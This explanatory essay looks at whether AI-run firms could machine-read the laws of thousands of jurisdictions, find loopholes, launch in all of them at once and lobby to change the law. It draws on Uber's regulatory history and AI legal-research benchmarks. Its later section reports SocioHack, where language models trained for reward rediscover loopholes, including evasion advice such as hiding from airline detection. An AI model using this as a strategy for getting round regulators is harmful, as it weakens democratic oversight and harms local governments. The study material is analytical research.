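# Automated search for legal gaps and simultaneous launches across jurisdictions by AI-run firms

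## How ride-hailing outran local law, and why AI might do it faster

Ride-hailing companies connect passengers with drivers through a phone app. In the early 2010s, the American companies Uber and Lyft opened in many cities where taxi law did not clearly permit their service, and in some where it clearly banned it. Governments responded separately over about five years, and by the time most of them had settled on rules, the companies were big enough to help write them.

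AI-run firms might repeat that history faster. An AI-run firm is a business in which software makes most operating decisions, whether or not people own it or are legally responsible for it. The argument is that such a firm could read the rules of thousands of jurisdictions (territories that can make or enforce their own rules, such as cities, states or countries), find usable gaps, launch in all of those jurisdictions at once and supply the bills that would legalise its operations. Most of the evidence concerns single steps of this sequence or firms run by people, including the ride-hailing companies on which the argument is modelled.

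### Regulatory entrepreneurship

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, the legal scholars Pollman and Barry (2017) named the strategy of entering a business where "changing the law is a significant part of the business plan". A regulatory entrepreneur knows from the start that the present law is unclear or unfavorable, and counts on changing it. Tesla, for example, set out to sell cars directly to buyers although many states required manufacturers to sell through independent dealers. Ordinary corporate lobbying is mostly defensive, as when carmakers lobby against fuel-efficiency rules to protect their profits.

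Barry and Pollman (2016), in the manuscript of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, also distinguish the strategy from regulatory arbitrage, in which the parties to a deal change its form but not its substance so that a less strict rule applies. They add that a company can get what it wants without a change to the written law if a regulator credibly promises not to enforce it.

The companies they describe opened first and sought legal approval afterwards, relying on an aggressively favourable reading of the law. The companies grew fast, often by selling below cost, so that a ban would anger many voters, a strategy commentators called growing "too big to ban". They also used their apps to get customers to campaign for them, and hired lobbyists and political insiders as older companies do.

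According to Barry and Pollman, this strategy is more likely to work for a business that can add users quickly and cheaply, communicates with them often, and appeals widely. It also helps to know where users live, because legislators listen to their constituents. Affluent users help because their support is correlated with policy change in the studies Barry and Pollman cite, and users of modest means help because their stories are persuasive.

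Which law a company challenges matters as much. A company can treat a small civil fine as a running cost, but few executives will risk prison. Some states make it a felony to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, so mobile payment companies have been cautious about licensing. State and local law is a better target than national law, since it changes faster, costs less to influence and lets the company choose where to fight. Companies also tend to do better with politicians than with judges. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both lost copyright cases in federal court and went bankrupt. Still, the makers of video recorders won in the Supreme Court, and Federal Express got Congress to deregulate air cargo in 1977, though only after its largest competitor unexpectedly changed sides.

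### From cease-and-desist letters to state law

Uber started in 2009 and Lyft in 2012. In 2012 the California Public Utilities Commission sent cease-and-desist letters to both companies and to their rival Sidecar, according to WNYC's *California Becomes First in Nation to Regulate Ride-Sharing* (2013). Uber reportedly ignored such an order in San Francisco, its first city. On 19 September 2013 the commission reversed its position and announced rules for "transportation network companies", a new category for apps whose drivers use their own cars (CPUC, 2013). The companies could now operate legally, and the commission could require driver training and insurance of $1 million per incident.

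Orders to stop had little effect elsewhere either. In July 2014 the New York attorney general's office complained in court that Lyft was going ahead with its launch despite warnings from three agencies. Barry and Pollman recount that when Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds of them wrote to him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone. Several weeks later Uber received a temporary permit, which its lobbyists had proposed. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, tried to limit the company's growth, but city hall received over 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

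Colorado passed the first state ride-hailing statute in 2014, and by June 2017, 48 states and the District of Columbia had some kind of ride-hailing law, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. Vermont became the forty-ninth state with statewide regulations in 2018, according to Theall's *Dear Ms. Councilwoman, "What Can You Do About Uber in the City?"*.

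New York City returned to the question that same year, when its council voted for a minimum wage for drivers and what Reuters' *New York City votes to cap Uber, Lyft vehicle licenses* (2018) called the first such cap by any major US city. New York City Council's *L.L. 2018/147* (2018) stopped new for-hire vehicle licences for twelve months. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) kept the pause in place, with an exception for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Licensed vehicles numbered 103,618, down from 120,126 in August 2019, but Uber and Lyft trips rose 4.9% in a year, to 22.1 million in December 2025. So the cap has held down the fleet without shrinking the service. The commission has also regulated drivers' pay since 2019. The companies got round the minimum by sometimes locking drivers out of the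 apps, and the commission added protections against this only in June 2025.

### Did the cities check the companies?

City-by-city action checked the ride-hailing companies in New York but not in most of the United States, because of preemption, in which a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to regulate something. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) counted 41 states whose laws took away some or all of the cities' power over ride-hailing. It was written for advocacy groups that oppose such laws, but a source with less of a stake gives a similar total. Mobility Lab cites a tally by the Texas A&M institute, as of August 2017, of 33 states that preempted local rules explicitly and seven more that did so in part.

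Between 2014 and 2016, twenty Texas cities approved their own rules for ride-hailing. Uber and Lyft left Austin over its fingerprint checks for drivers, which the city's voters had backed. In May 2017 the legislature passed a statewide bill that nullified every local rule, and the companies returned. According to Borkholder and colleagues, the disputes with cities helped the companies, because withdrawing a popular service, or threatening to, created a crisis that they then asked the state to solve. The same approach failed in Oregon after the public learned that Uber had used a program to identify city regulators and show them "ghost cars" in place of real ones. Portland opened an investigation, and the state bill to override local rules died.

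Little has changed since. The University Transportation Research Center's *Mobilizing for Fair Regulation & Competition with Transportation Network Companies (TNCs)* (2026), which a taxi trade foundation commissioned, reports that these companies are regulated at the state level "with little exception" and that New York City is the only place with a vehicle cap.

Cities tried to regulate ride-hailing, sometimes with their voters' support, and most of them lost the authority to do so. State laws did bring insurance and background checks, and elected legislatures passed them. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) finds overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback in such episodes. These points bear on whether the outcome was legitimate, but they don't change the fact that cities lost power.

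The campaign took a lot of paid human work. Borkholder and colleagues report that Uber had 370 active lobbyists in 44 states in 2016, and that it wrote or co-wrote the original drafts of bills in Oregon and Ohio. If AI makes any of this work cheaper, a much smaller firm could attempt a similar campaign.

### Avoidance, evasion and unclear law

People use "loophole" for conduct of very different legal standing. Strictly, a legal gap is conduct that a rule's wording permits or fails to reach, although its purpose would forbid it. Using one is lawful avoidance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies how companies might use gaps in the European Union's AI Act, and lists only strategies that obey the letter of the law, defeat its intent and benefit the company. One of its historical examples is a 2001 Chrysler model, which the company designed to count as a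 light truck rather than a passenger car so that it would face less strict environmental requirements.

Unlawful evasion is breaking a rule that applies. After France passed a transport law that clearly made Uber's UberPop service illegal, the company refused to shut it down and paid its drivers' fines.

Some conduct falls between the two, and nobody can confidently call it legal or illegal until an authority rules. Ride-hailing in private cars was in that position in California before September 2013. The commission treated it as illegal in its cease-and-desist letters, and the companies disagreed. In a July 2013 statement, *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013), Uber said that its core service used professionally licensed drivers and could continue unchanged, while its peer-to-peer service still awaited a long-term framework.

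So the same company ran one service that was legally safe, another whose legality was uncertain, and a third, in Paris, that openly broke the law. Each label applies only to a specific service, place and date. The labels are also hard for outsiders to apply. Barry and Pollman observe that a motivated company can manufacture a grey area by claiming that lawmakers cannot have meant to cover a business model that did not yet exist.

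Stopping lawful avoidance takes a government longer than stopping evasion, because it must write a new rule rather than just enforce an existing one. This is why the AI argument relies so heavily on legal gaps.

### How many jurisdictions there are

The United States had 38,779 general-purpose local governments in 2017, according to a census figure cited in *A National Zoning Atlas to Inform Housing Research, Policy, and Public Participation* (Xu, Markley and colleagues, 2023). The newest count, from *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026), is 38,704 for 2025, made up of 3,031 counties, 19,489 municipalities and 16,184 townships. School districts and special districts raise the total to 91,438, but these exist to run specific services such as schools, water systems and fire protection.

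Even the smaller number is an upper limit, because many townships will have no rule on a given trade, and where a state has preempted its cities a company faces one rulebook instead of dozens. Ride-hailing companies dealt with many local regulators at the start and mostly state regulators by the end. A firm that hopes to do the same may have to read tens of thousands of codes before it opens, but persuade only about fifty legislatures to let it keep operating.

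### The AI argument as a chain

Set out step by step, the argument has seven links.

1. **Read the law.** The firm collects and interprets the rules that bear on its business in every place it wants to enter. People do this slowly: Xu and colleagues mention a zoning map of 101 Massachusetts municipalities that took ten years.
2. **Find gaps.** It picks out conduct that the wording permits or misses, an ability that researchers have begun to test in language models.
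3. **Form companies.** It sets up legal entities where it needs them, with an accountable human (an identifiable person whom the law can hold responsible for the company's conduct) wherever the law insists on one.
4. **Obtain permission or do without it.** It gets the licences, or finds a business that requires none, or opens regardless.
5. **Get paid.** Banks, card networks, processors or digital-currency systems, together called payment rails, agree to carry its money.
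6. **Launch everywhere.** It opens in many jurisdictions within days, a simultaneous launch, so that no government can learn from another's experience first.
7. **Change the law.** It secures statutes, preemption or settled non-enforcement before the authorities close the gap, perhaps with a model bill, a template written for introduction in many legislatures.

The conclusion holds only if every link the business depends on holds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a business depends on five links, and each holds with probability 0.8 given that the earlier ones did. The whole sequence then succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three, even though each step is likely. But different businesses depend on different links. An online service that no jurisdiction licenses can skip the permission step, and a firm that relies on a gap in the law doesn't need to change the law unless somebody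 tries to close the gap. Some failures also do more damage than others. A refused licence keeps the firm out of one city, whereas losing its payment processor may shut it out of every city at once.

Several writers have argued for parts of this argument. Pollman and Barry predicted in 2017 that regulatory entrepreneurship would increase, partly because technology makes political mobilisation easier. Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit whom they quote, had already argued that regulators would probably need longer to debate, pass and enforce new rules than the home-rental company Airbnb, "moving at internet speed", would need to become viable worldwide. Yew and colleagues report that the security writer Bruce Schneier compares loopholes in legal codes to vulnerabilities in computer code, and tax lawyers to hackers who look for them. Yew and colleagues apply the same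 adversarial thinking to AI regulation. None of these works follows an AI-run firm from the first reading of a statute to the passage of a new one. The full argument goes further than they do, and assumes that software could do the reading, drafting and filing in days while councils and legislatures take as long as they do now.

The ride-hailing precedent supports that idea less than it first seems to, because Uber expanded in stages. It could start where its prospects were good, wait where they were poor, and launch around a reluctant city first. In 2014 it started service across the river from Portland and in the suburbs before entering Portland itself. Barry and Pollman count this freedom to choose which governments to challenge among the main attractions of state and local law. A firm that launches everywhere at once gives up most of that freedom. Launching simultaneously keeps governments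 from learning from each other, but it also keeps the firm from learning from earlier launches, so if it misreads a statute that many jurisdictions share, it repeats the mistake in many places in the same week.

The other difficulty is building a base of loyal users. Uber was protected in Virginia and New York by the many people who already relied on it and would write to officials about it. The company had won them with low fares and a lot of investors' money. A firm that is three days old may operate in a thousand cities without anyone relying on it in any of them.

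## Reading the law of thousands of jurisdictions by machine

A firm that wants to open in thousands of places at once has to know the rules in each. A statutory survey compares the law on one question across many jurisdictions, and is slow to produce by hand. The US Department of Labor, for example, publishes a survey of state unemployment insurance laws. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) reports that about half a dozen government lawyers spend roughly six months on it, though it covers only the states, the District of Columbia and two territories. Software built on language models can now answer many of the same questions in days, and it has found provisions that the lawyers missed. It also makes errors that would matter a great deal to a firm about to open in 10,000 towns.

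### From a town's website to an answer

The first job is to collect the codes. State law is fairly easy to get: Hariri and Ho assembled 1.8 million sections of statute from all fifty states, along with the regulations of 45. Local law is harder. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody keeps a central register of which publisher hosts which town's code, and that the publishers built their websites for people to browse. Peskoff and colleagues had to write separate download routines for different publishers and work around fifteen-second delays, anti-bot measures and cities that share a name. They collected the codes of 9,239 cities and counties, about seven million pages. The hard part is getting the documents, since converting the page images to text cost roughly $0.30 per 1,000 pages, or some $2,100 in total.

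Suppose the firm sells goods door to door and wants to know where it needs a permit. One ordinance in that collection bars any "direct seller" from selling in the city without a permit "as provided herein". Before software can use that sentence, it has to split the code into sections and record where each one sits among the titles, chapters and subsections, because a subsection often makes sense only when read with the text above it. It then attaches the text that a lawyer would look up, such as the definition of "direct seller" and the sections that "herein" refers to. A keyword filter discards sections that contain none of the expected terms, which saves computing time. A language model checks whether each remaining section, read with its attachments, answers the question. The software gives its answer with a citation so that somebody can check it.

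STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant from Stanford University, works in roughly this way. *What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, reports a test of what each part of the system contributes when it lists federal crimes. Without the attached context, 58% of the provisions that the language model flagged belonged on the list. Better instructions raised the figure to 76%, and adding basic context raised it to 96%. Every version found at least 98% of the crimes, so the context mainly removed false hits. San Francisco's government, whose municipal code and board resolutions contain nearly 16 million words, has used STARA to list the city's commissions, according to Stanford Law School's *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology*.

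In the other common design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first retrieves the passages most similar to the question and shows the model only those. *The Costs of Housing Regulation* (Bartik, Gupta and Milo, 2026) applies this design to municipal zoning codes. Its software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and ranks the passages by closeness to the question. A second model then re-ranks the best fifty, and the software passes about 3,000 words to the model that answers the question.

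There was little choice but to use retrieval for the biggest cities, because their ordinances were too long for a model to read whole. New York City's come to 17.1 million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), and the largest commercial models considered accepted two million. Retrieval also improved the answers for small towns. When an older model received whole ordinances, it answered "I don't know" to 38.7% of numerical questions, against 12.9% with retrieval. In *Measuring Housing Regulations at Scale*, on his blog arpitrage, Gupta attributes this to models being much more reliable at classifying a single sentence than at finding the right one in a long document.

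### The unemployment insurance test

Hariri and Ho turned the Labor Department's survey into a set of test questions, LaborBench. In March 2026, Afane, Hariri and colleagues presented *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, which tested STARA and the AI survey tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell to lawyers on 1,647 yes/no questions from LaborBench. One was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits.

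In the results below, accuracy is the share of all answers that were right. Precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that it found.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best RAG system from the 2025 test | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
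| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correction | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Both commercial tools did worse than a RAG system that used older models. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" so often that its precision was no better than if it had always answered "yes". The Lexis tool gave far fewer wrong "yes" answers but missed most of the cases where "yes" was correct.

The correction in the last row came from checking the statutes in 181 cases where STARA had answered "yes" and the government survey had "no". The researchers found that STARA was right in 135 of these cases because the department's lawyers had missed a provision. California's entry, for instance, listed only financial hardship as a ground for letting people keep an overpayment, although the statute has others. Michigan's entries had nine such omissions. The lawyers' keyword searches can fail when a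 state uses unusual wording, and relevant language may be in a definition or a cross-reference.

STARA's 92% is not directly comparable with the commercial tools' 58% and 64%, because the researchers corrected only STARA's score. The like-for-like figure for STARA is 83%. Westlaw's tool had 596 apparent false positives, too many to review. On three question types that the team did examine, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives turned out to be right, as did 3 of Lexis's 8 and 7 of STARA's 9, so a full correction would probably have raised the commercial tools' scores less than STARA's. Westlaw's tool also accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation they gave the other tools.

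Even the 92% may be slightly too high. The team included some of STARA's developers, and nobody systematically rechecked the cases that STARA and the department both marked "no", so any provision that both missed still counts as a correct answer.

### How the tools go wrong

Some errors are misreadings. STARA misread a Michigan statute that lets agencies share food-stamp information as letting them deduct food-stamp debts. Westlaw's tool attributed the same power to Alaska and cited four provisions, none of which grants it. The citations make such an answer look well researched, and a reader has to check all four to find that it is wrong.

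Many of STARA's 44 reasoning errors involved expired provisions, which legislatures often leave in the code. For example, STARA reported that Michigan calculates benefits by a method that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The researchers partly blame the questions, which didn't specify whether expired provisions counted. A firm can remove that ambiguity by asking about the law in force on a given date, but it has to think to do so in advance for every trade it enters. In two other cases, STARA cited the wrong state's law.

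STARA also missed 69 provisions, 24 of them in two of the forty question types. The keyword filters were largely responsible, because they discarded sections with unexpected phrasing before they reached the language model. In the door-to-door example, a filter for "seller" and "peddler" would discard an ordinance about "hawkers". Some other answers were not in the statutes. Utah, Oregon and Nevada set their rules on seeking part-time work in regulations or agency policy, which STARA had not searched.

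The commercial tools can also be inconsistent. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. *Coming Soon*, UNC Law Library's account of a short trial of the Westlaw and Lexis tools, warns that a prompt's wording affects the results and recommends the tools as research aids rather than sources of definitive answers.

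The most dangerous kind of error depends on how a firm phrases its question. If it asks whether a town requires a permit, the most dangerous error is a missed requirement, because the firm will open without a permit it needs. A tool with Lexis's 29% recall would miss about seven in ten permit requirements. If the firm instead asks whether the code leaves its business unregulated, the most dangerous error is a false "yes". A cautious firm could ask both questions and hold off on opening wherever the answers conflict.

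### Zoning codes in 5,800 municipalities

Unemployment insurance is state law, but a firm opening in thousands of places mostly needs to read local codes. The best evidence on reading these by machine comes from Bartik and colleagues, who use a language model to turn regulatory documents into data, a method they call generative regulatory measurement. The April 2026 version of their paper covers more than 5,800 municipalities and twenty questions, such as whether a town allows apartment buildings and how large a building plot must be. The sample includes 25% of American municipalities and 6% of townships. It leans towards larger places, so it covers 63% of the people who live under municipal zoning.

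Bartik and colleagues checked the answers against an earlier study by the Pioneer Institute, whose researchers had classified the zoning rules of 187 municipalities around Boston by hand. They set aside thirty municipalities at random, used others to refine their instructions to the model, and ran the final check on the thirty only once. The model answered 96% of the yes/no questions correctly. Its answers to the numerical questions had an average correlation of 0.87 with the right answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. They then checked the answers to a few questions by hand for thirty more municipalities across the country and thirty in California, and found accuracy between 89% and 100%.

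These are good results for GPT-4 Turbo, a model that first appeared in 2023, but they slightly overstate the method's accuracy. The Pioneer data described the rules as of 2004, and the researchers corrected it only where the model disagreed with it, so an error that the model shared with the old data would count as a success. They also dropped ambiguous cases from the additional hand checks, but a firm can't skip an ambiguous town if it wants to open there.

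The correlation of 0.87 means that towns with high numbers in reality also tend to have high numbers in the data. That is what economists need to compare regions, but a firm that wants to stay just under a town's limit needs the exact figure, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee. On one question, the longest street frontage that a town requires for a house plot, the correlation reached only 0.70 even with the full method.

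The method also needed a lot of human preparation. Given only the Pioneer Institute's original wording, the model got 83.5% of yes/no questions right. Rephrasing the questions raised this to 86%, and adding background explanations of zoning concepts raised it to about 94%. The rest of the gain came from breaking questions into steps. For example, the model would first list the districts that allow single-family houses, then look up the frontage rule in each. Because this preparation was a fixed cost, the method became cheaper than human researchers only when it covered about 300 municipalities or more. A firm launching in thousands of towns is well past that point, but it would have to repeat some of the preparation for each new trade. Newer models may need less preparation.

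Of the model's remaining mistakes in the thirty test municipalities, nine were misreadings of the right passage and two were failures to retrieve it. Four more disagreements were over questions with no clear answer in the ordinance.

### Small error rates across many places

A launch depends on several answers about each town's law, so 92% accuracy on each one can still leave a firm with at least one rule wrong in most towns. Suppose the firm needs ten answers per town, such as whether its trade requires a licence, whether it may operate from a private home, and whether the town limits its hours. If each answer is right 92% of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right in about 43% of towns (0.92¹⁰). At the 96% that Bartik and colleagues report, all ten are right in about 66% of towns.

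The weakest assumption here is that errors are independent. If they cluster in certain towns, perhaps because those towns have badly drafted codes, more of the other towns will have all ten answers right. Clustering by question slightly lowers the share of towns with no errors. With eight questions at 96% accuracy and two at 76%, the average is still 92%, but all ten answers are right in only about 42% of towns. STARA's misses did cluster by question, but that makes them easier to fix, since the firm can send the two hard questions to a lawyer.

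False alarms are another problem when gaps are rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 towns have a legal gap the firm could use, and its tool has STARA's corrected recall of 0.89. The tool would find about 445 of the 500. The number of false gaps it adds depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of towns without a gap that it flags anyway.

Afane and colleagues don't report that rate, but it follows from their precision of 0.94 if half of the benchmark's true answers are "yes". Out of 1,000 questions, 500 would then have the answer "yes", and the tool would find 445 of them. If those 445 make up 94% of everything it flags, it has also flagged about 28 of the 500 questions whose answer is "no", a false-alarm rate of about 5.7%. (The error counts in the paper suggest that about 47% of the corrected answers were "yes" and that the rate was a little over 5%, so the assumption is close.)

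The tool wrongly answers "yes" for 5.7% of the 9,500 towns without a gap, or about 540 towns. This gives the firm a list of 985 towns, of which only 45% have the gap. In the benchmark, 94% of the tool's "yes" answers were right. The tool's error rates are the same in this example, but towns without the gap far outnumber towns with it, so false alarms make up more of the list.

The calculation assumes that a tool tested on state unemployment statutes would do equally well on town codes. It also assumes that a tool able to answer known questions could also recognise unintended gaps that nobody has yet described, which is a different skill.

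A list that is 45% right is still useful because it reduces the checking. At an hour per town, 25 lawyers could check the 985 towns on the list in about a week, while checking all 10,000 would take them ten weeks. A second automated pass would be cheaper than the lawyers. If it had the same error rates as the first pass and its errors were independent, it would keep about 396 of the real gaps and only about 31 of the false ones. But two models may well misread the same confusing section in the same way, so the gain would probably be smaller. If a firm opened in all 985 towns without checking, it would have no gap to rely on in 540 of them.

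### Results with models from 2026

Newer models have improved on parts of this work. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on research questions written by practising lawyers. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every element the lawyers marked as required, about nine on average. On 5 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8%, and three other models were within half a percentage point of it. If errors on each element were independent, a model with that score would get each element right about 94% of the time, so the earlier calculation about ten answers still applies to the best current models.

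AI models are still weak at comparing jurisdictions. They averaged 20.7% on questions that require reconciling several authorities, including comparisons between jurisdictions, against 28.4% overall. Vals AI found this gap in every model. Its earlier study, *VLAIR* (2025), also found that scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction. Lawyers are an imperfect standard too. In the same study, they scored 69% overall without AI, while the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%.

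Models do much better when the task is narrow. The top model on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a collection of short legal tasks, scores 88.6%. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same facts under the law of China, California and Germany. GPT-5.6 was right 99.6% of the time when the question named one jurisdiction. When it had to match each of several conclusions to the right jurisdiction, it got the whole set right only 43.7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so 86.9% of the time. The 99.6% score is partly an artefact, because *CrossLex* kept only questions on which three other models had agreed. Even on the single-jurisdiction questions, GPT-5.6 scored only 60 out of 100 for naming the right legal sources.

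A firm would do better to ask about one place at a time, as the better Lexis results with three states also suggest. The runs don't depend on each other, so they can easily be done at the same time. STARA took about twenty minutes to answer five questions for one state. At that speed, ten questions in each of 10,000 places would take about nine months in sequence, but less than three days with a hundred copies running at once.

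The price is not prohibitive either. Muse Spark 1.3 Max, which came within half a point of the top score on *Legal Research Bench*, cost $0.59 per question, so a hundred thousand questions would cost $59,000. With Gemini 4 Carbon, at $8.74 per question, they would cost $874,000. Permit questions may be simpler than the benchmark's, and so cheaper to answer. But none of these 2026 tests involved thousands of local codes, so they don't show how much the newest models would improve on the results of Bartik and colleagues.

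### What the published text leaves out

Even software that read every document perfectly would miss rules outside its collection, and the available collections lack many local codes. Peskoff and colleagues describe their collection as nearly all the publicly available municipal and county codes. Its 9,239 codes cover about 41% of the country's roughly 22,500 counties and municipalities, a total that excludes townships. Some of the remaining places may have few ordinances. Others have rules on paper in a clerk's office, so software that finds nothing can't tell whether a town has no rule or hasn't published it.

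Even where the text of a law is available, that law may not apply. The state may have preempted a city's rule, and a county rule may not apply inside a city. Peskoff and colleagues caution that their collection doesn't determine which level of government has authority over a given business. A firm has to work that out by reconciling state statutes and constitutions, city charters and court decisions, which is the kind of task current models do worst.

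The text also goes out of date. Bartik and colleagues downloaded their ordinances in the autumn of 2023, more than two years before the latest version of their paper. When they compared the model's answers with the 2004 data, most of the disagreements arose because towns had since changed their rules. A firm would need to download everything again shortly before launching. Even then, it could easily miss a ban passed the week before, because publishers may take time to add a new ordinance to the online code.

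The wording of an ordinance partly shows how much discretion officials have. Many ordinances provide that an officer "may" issue a citation or that a board may refuse a permit on broad grounds. Peskoff and colleagues trained a model to score how far each ordinance leaves enforcement to officials' choice, and a firm could use such scores to avoid towns where one hostile official could stop it. But the scores reflect another language model's judgments of the wording and contain no information about what officials do.

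Legal codes don't show how officials enforce them. Someone who read only Virginia's statutes could not have predicted that the state would back down over Uber. A town may not have enforced a licensing rule for decades, or may be ready to use a general nuisance ordinance against any business that annoys the neighbours.

People who survey laws by hand fill some of these holes by asking officials. The Pioneer Institute's researchers did this when they couldn't find an answer in the ordinances. An AI-run firm could email thousands of clerks in an afternoon, but each email would also warn a town that somebody was planning to open there, which a firm that launches everywhere at once has good reason to avoid.

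## Finding loopholes in legal texts

To find a loophole, a reader must find and understand the right passage, work out what the rule is for, and think of conduct that fits the wording but defeats the purpose. Reporting what the rule says requires only the first of these steps. For example, a town's code may require a permit for anyone who sells goods door to door. The idea of handing out free samples on the doorstep and taking orders online afterwards won't be in the code, so the searcher has to come up with it, then judge whether the wording allows it and whether it would be profitable.

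The ability to find new loopholes is hard to test. Researchers could check statutory survey tools against a list that government lawyers had made, but nobody has a list of undiscovered loopholes. Experimenters have instead used loopholes that governments later closed, tax shelters that the authorities already know about, and flaws that lawyers planted in statutes. Nearly all the evidence is therefore about finding problems that people already knew about.

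### A simulator built from closed loopholes

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, the researchers took real rules whose loopholes were later closed, such as a US rule on when company insiders may trade shares, and removed the amendments that had closed them. They then tested whether a language model would rediscover the same loopholes. Some of the rules come from private organizations, including airline ticket contracts and the NBA's salary cap.

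The main model tested was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which anyone can download. It receives a short description of the rules, its role and the scoring system, but is never asked to find loopholes. In the airline setting, for example, the model plays a traveller who earns one point for every dollar saved and fifty for arriving. It writes a plan in ordinary prose. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, identifies which actions on a hidden list the plan involves, applies hidden rules about their consequences and calculates a score.

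The researchers used these scores for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The model wrote six plans per round for ten rounds. A plan that broke a rule or made no sense received a reward of 0. A valid plan received 1 if it beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it didn't, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six. After each round, the software turned every successful loophole into a rule that forbade it, called a patch, and added the patch to the prompt, so the model had to keep finding new loopholes to receive full rewards.

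In the airline setting, the trained model suggested hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket with a connection in the city the traveller wants to reach and leaving there. It advised taking only carry-on bags, because checked bags go on to the ticket's final destination, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings. This single plan matched nine of the ten amendments that had closed loopholes in the real contracts. The advice about accounts helps the traveller avoid the airline's notice, which is closer to evasion than to using a gap in the wording, but SocioHack gives credit for both.

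Across the historical settings, the trained model recovered 61.25% of the known loopholes (its recall), and 90.85% of its plans matched one of them (its precision). A plan that used a real but unknown gap would lower precision, because it would count as an error. Of the distinct plans, 12.8% matched no known loophole. Liu and colleagues call these novel, but nobody has established that they would work outside the simulator.

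The other forty settings are invented. GPT-5.1 drafted twenty realistic ones, each built around a planted loophole, and human annotators refined them. GPT-5.1 then rewrote all twenty as fantasy, set in places such as a magical academy, without changing the rules or scoring. The table shows the share of known or planted loopholes that each method found when every method was allowed the same number of plans.

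| Method | Historical | Realistic invented | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling many plans from the untrained model | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches, no training | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, which recombines the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training for reward | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training was the best method only in the historical settings. In the fantasy settings, simple sampling beat it by 8.5 percentage points. Each fantasy setting concentrates its weaknesses around the planted loophole, so a method that keeps searching after each patch has less left to find. That may explain why training gained little there, but not why it did worse than sampling.

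A model trained only on the historical settings applied what it learned to the invented ones, where it beat models trained directly on them by more than 15 points. However, this result comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, and picking the best one afterwards overstates its performance.

For a firm, the untrained result may matter more than the trained one. Without special training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small, free model, found over half of the historical loopholes in sixty attempts. Liu and colleagues also trained four other downloadable models, which found between 46% and 52%, less than Qwen3-30B-A3B found untrained, so the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the training. They did not test any of the leading commercial models, which would probably do better.

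### Remembering or discovering

The historical loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model's pretraining data probably included descriptions of many of them. The model may therefore have recalled some of the 53.75% that it found without further training, and the experiment can't show how many.

The untrained model did even better in the fantasy settings, which had no familiar institutions to jog its memory, and this suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation. But the planted loopholes followed ten standard types from the scholarly literature, such as clustering just under a threshold, and may have been easier to find. The fantasy result shows that a model can recognise a familiar kind of flaw in an unfamiliar setting, but not what the model would have scored on the historical rules if it had never read about them.

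The results from the setting based on American drug patents could also reflect either discovery or recall. The patches from that training run appeared in roughly the order of the real reforms. The first matched a 2003 limit on the repeated thirty-month delays that patent holders could impose on generic drugs. The next ones limited paying generic makers to stay off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has considered but not passed. Liu and colleagues take these later patches as an example of novelty, but the bills are public and the model may have read about them too. A cleaner test would use only loopholes that became public after the model's training data ended.

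A firm planning a simultaneous launch might not care whether its software finds a new loophole or retrieves a known one. A loophole that one state has closed may still be open in others that copied the same wording, and a model trained on reports of the first state's scandal can search the other states' codes for it. But officials can read about the scandal too, so an attentive regulator may already be watching for a known loophole.

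### Patches and penalties

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical settings to see whether patching would eventually end the search. The model kept finding loopholes, 219 in all, and the software added 198 patches. Many of the later plans reused an earlier trick, presented differently to satisfy the new wording, so there were fewer than 219 distinct ideas. The researchers attribute this to the patches, which often banned the visible form of a trick but not the mechanism behind it.

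Still, the patches had an effect. Scores mostly peaked early and then declined. In the last round, no plans passed in four of the five settings, and one in six passed in the fifth, the airline setting. A firm cares about how much a loophole earns and how long it lasts, and the patches did better by that standard than by the number of loopholes.

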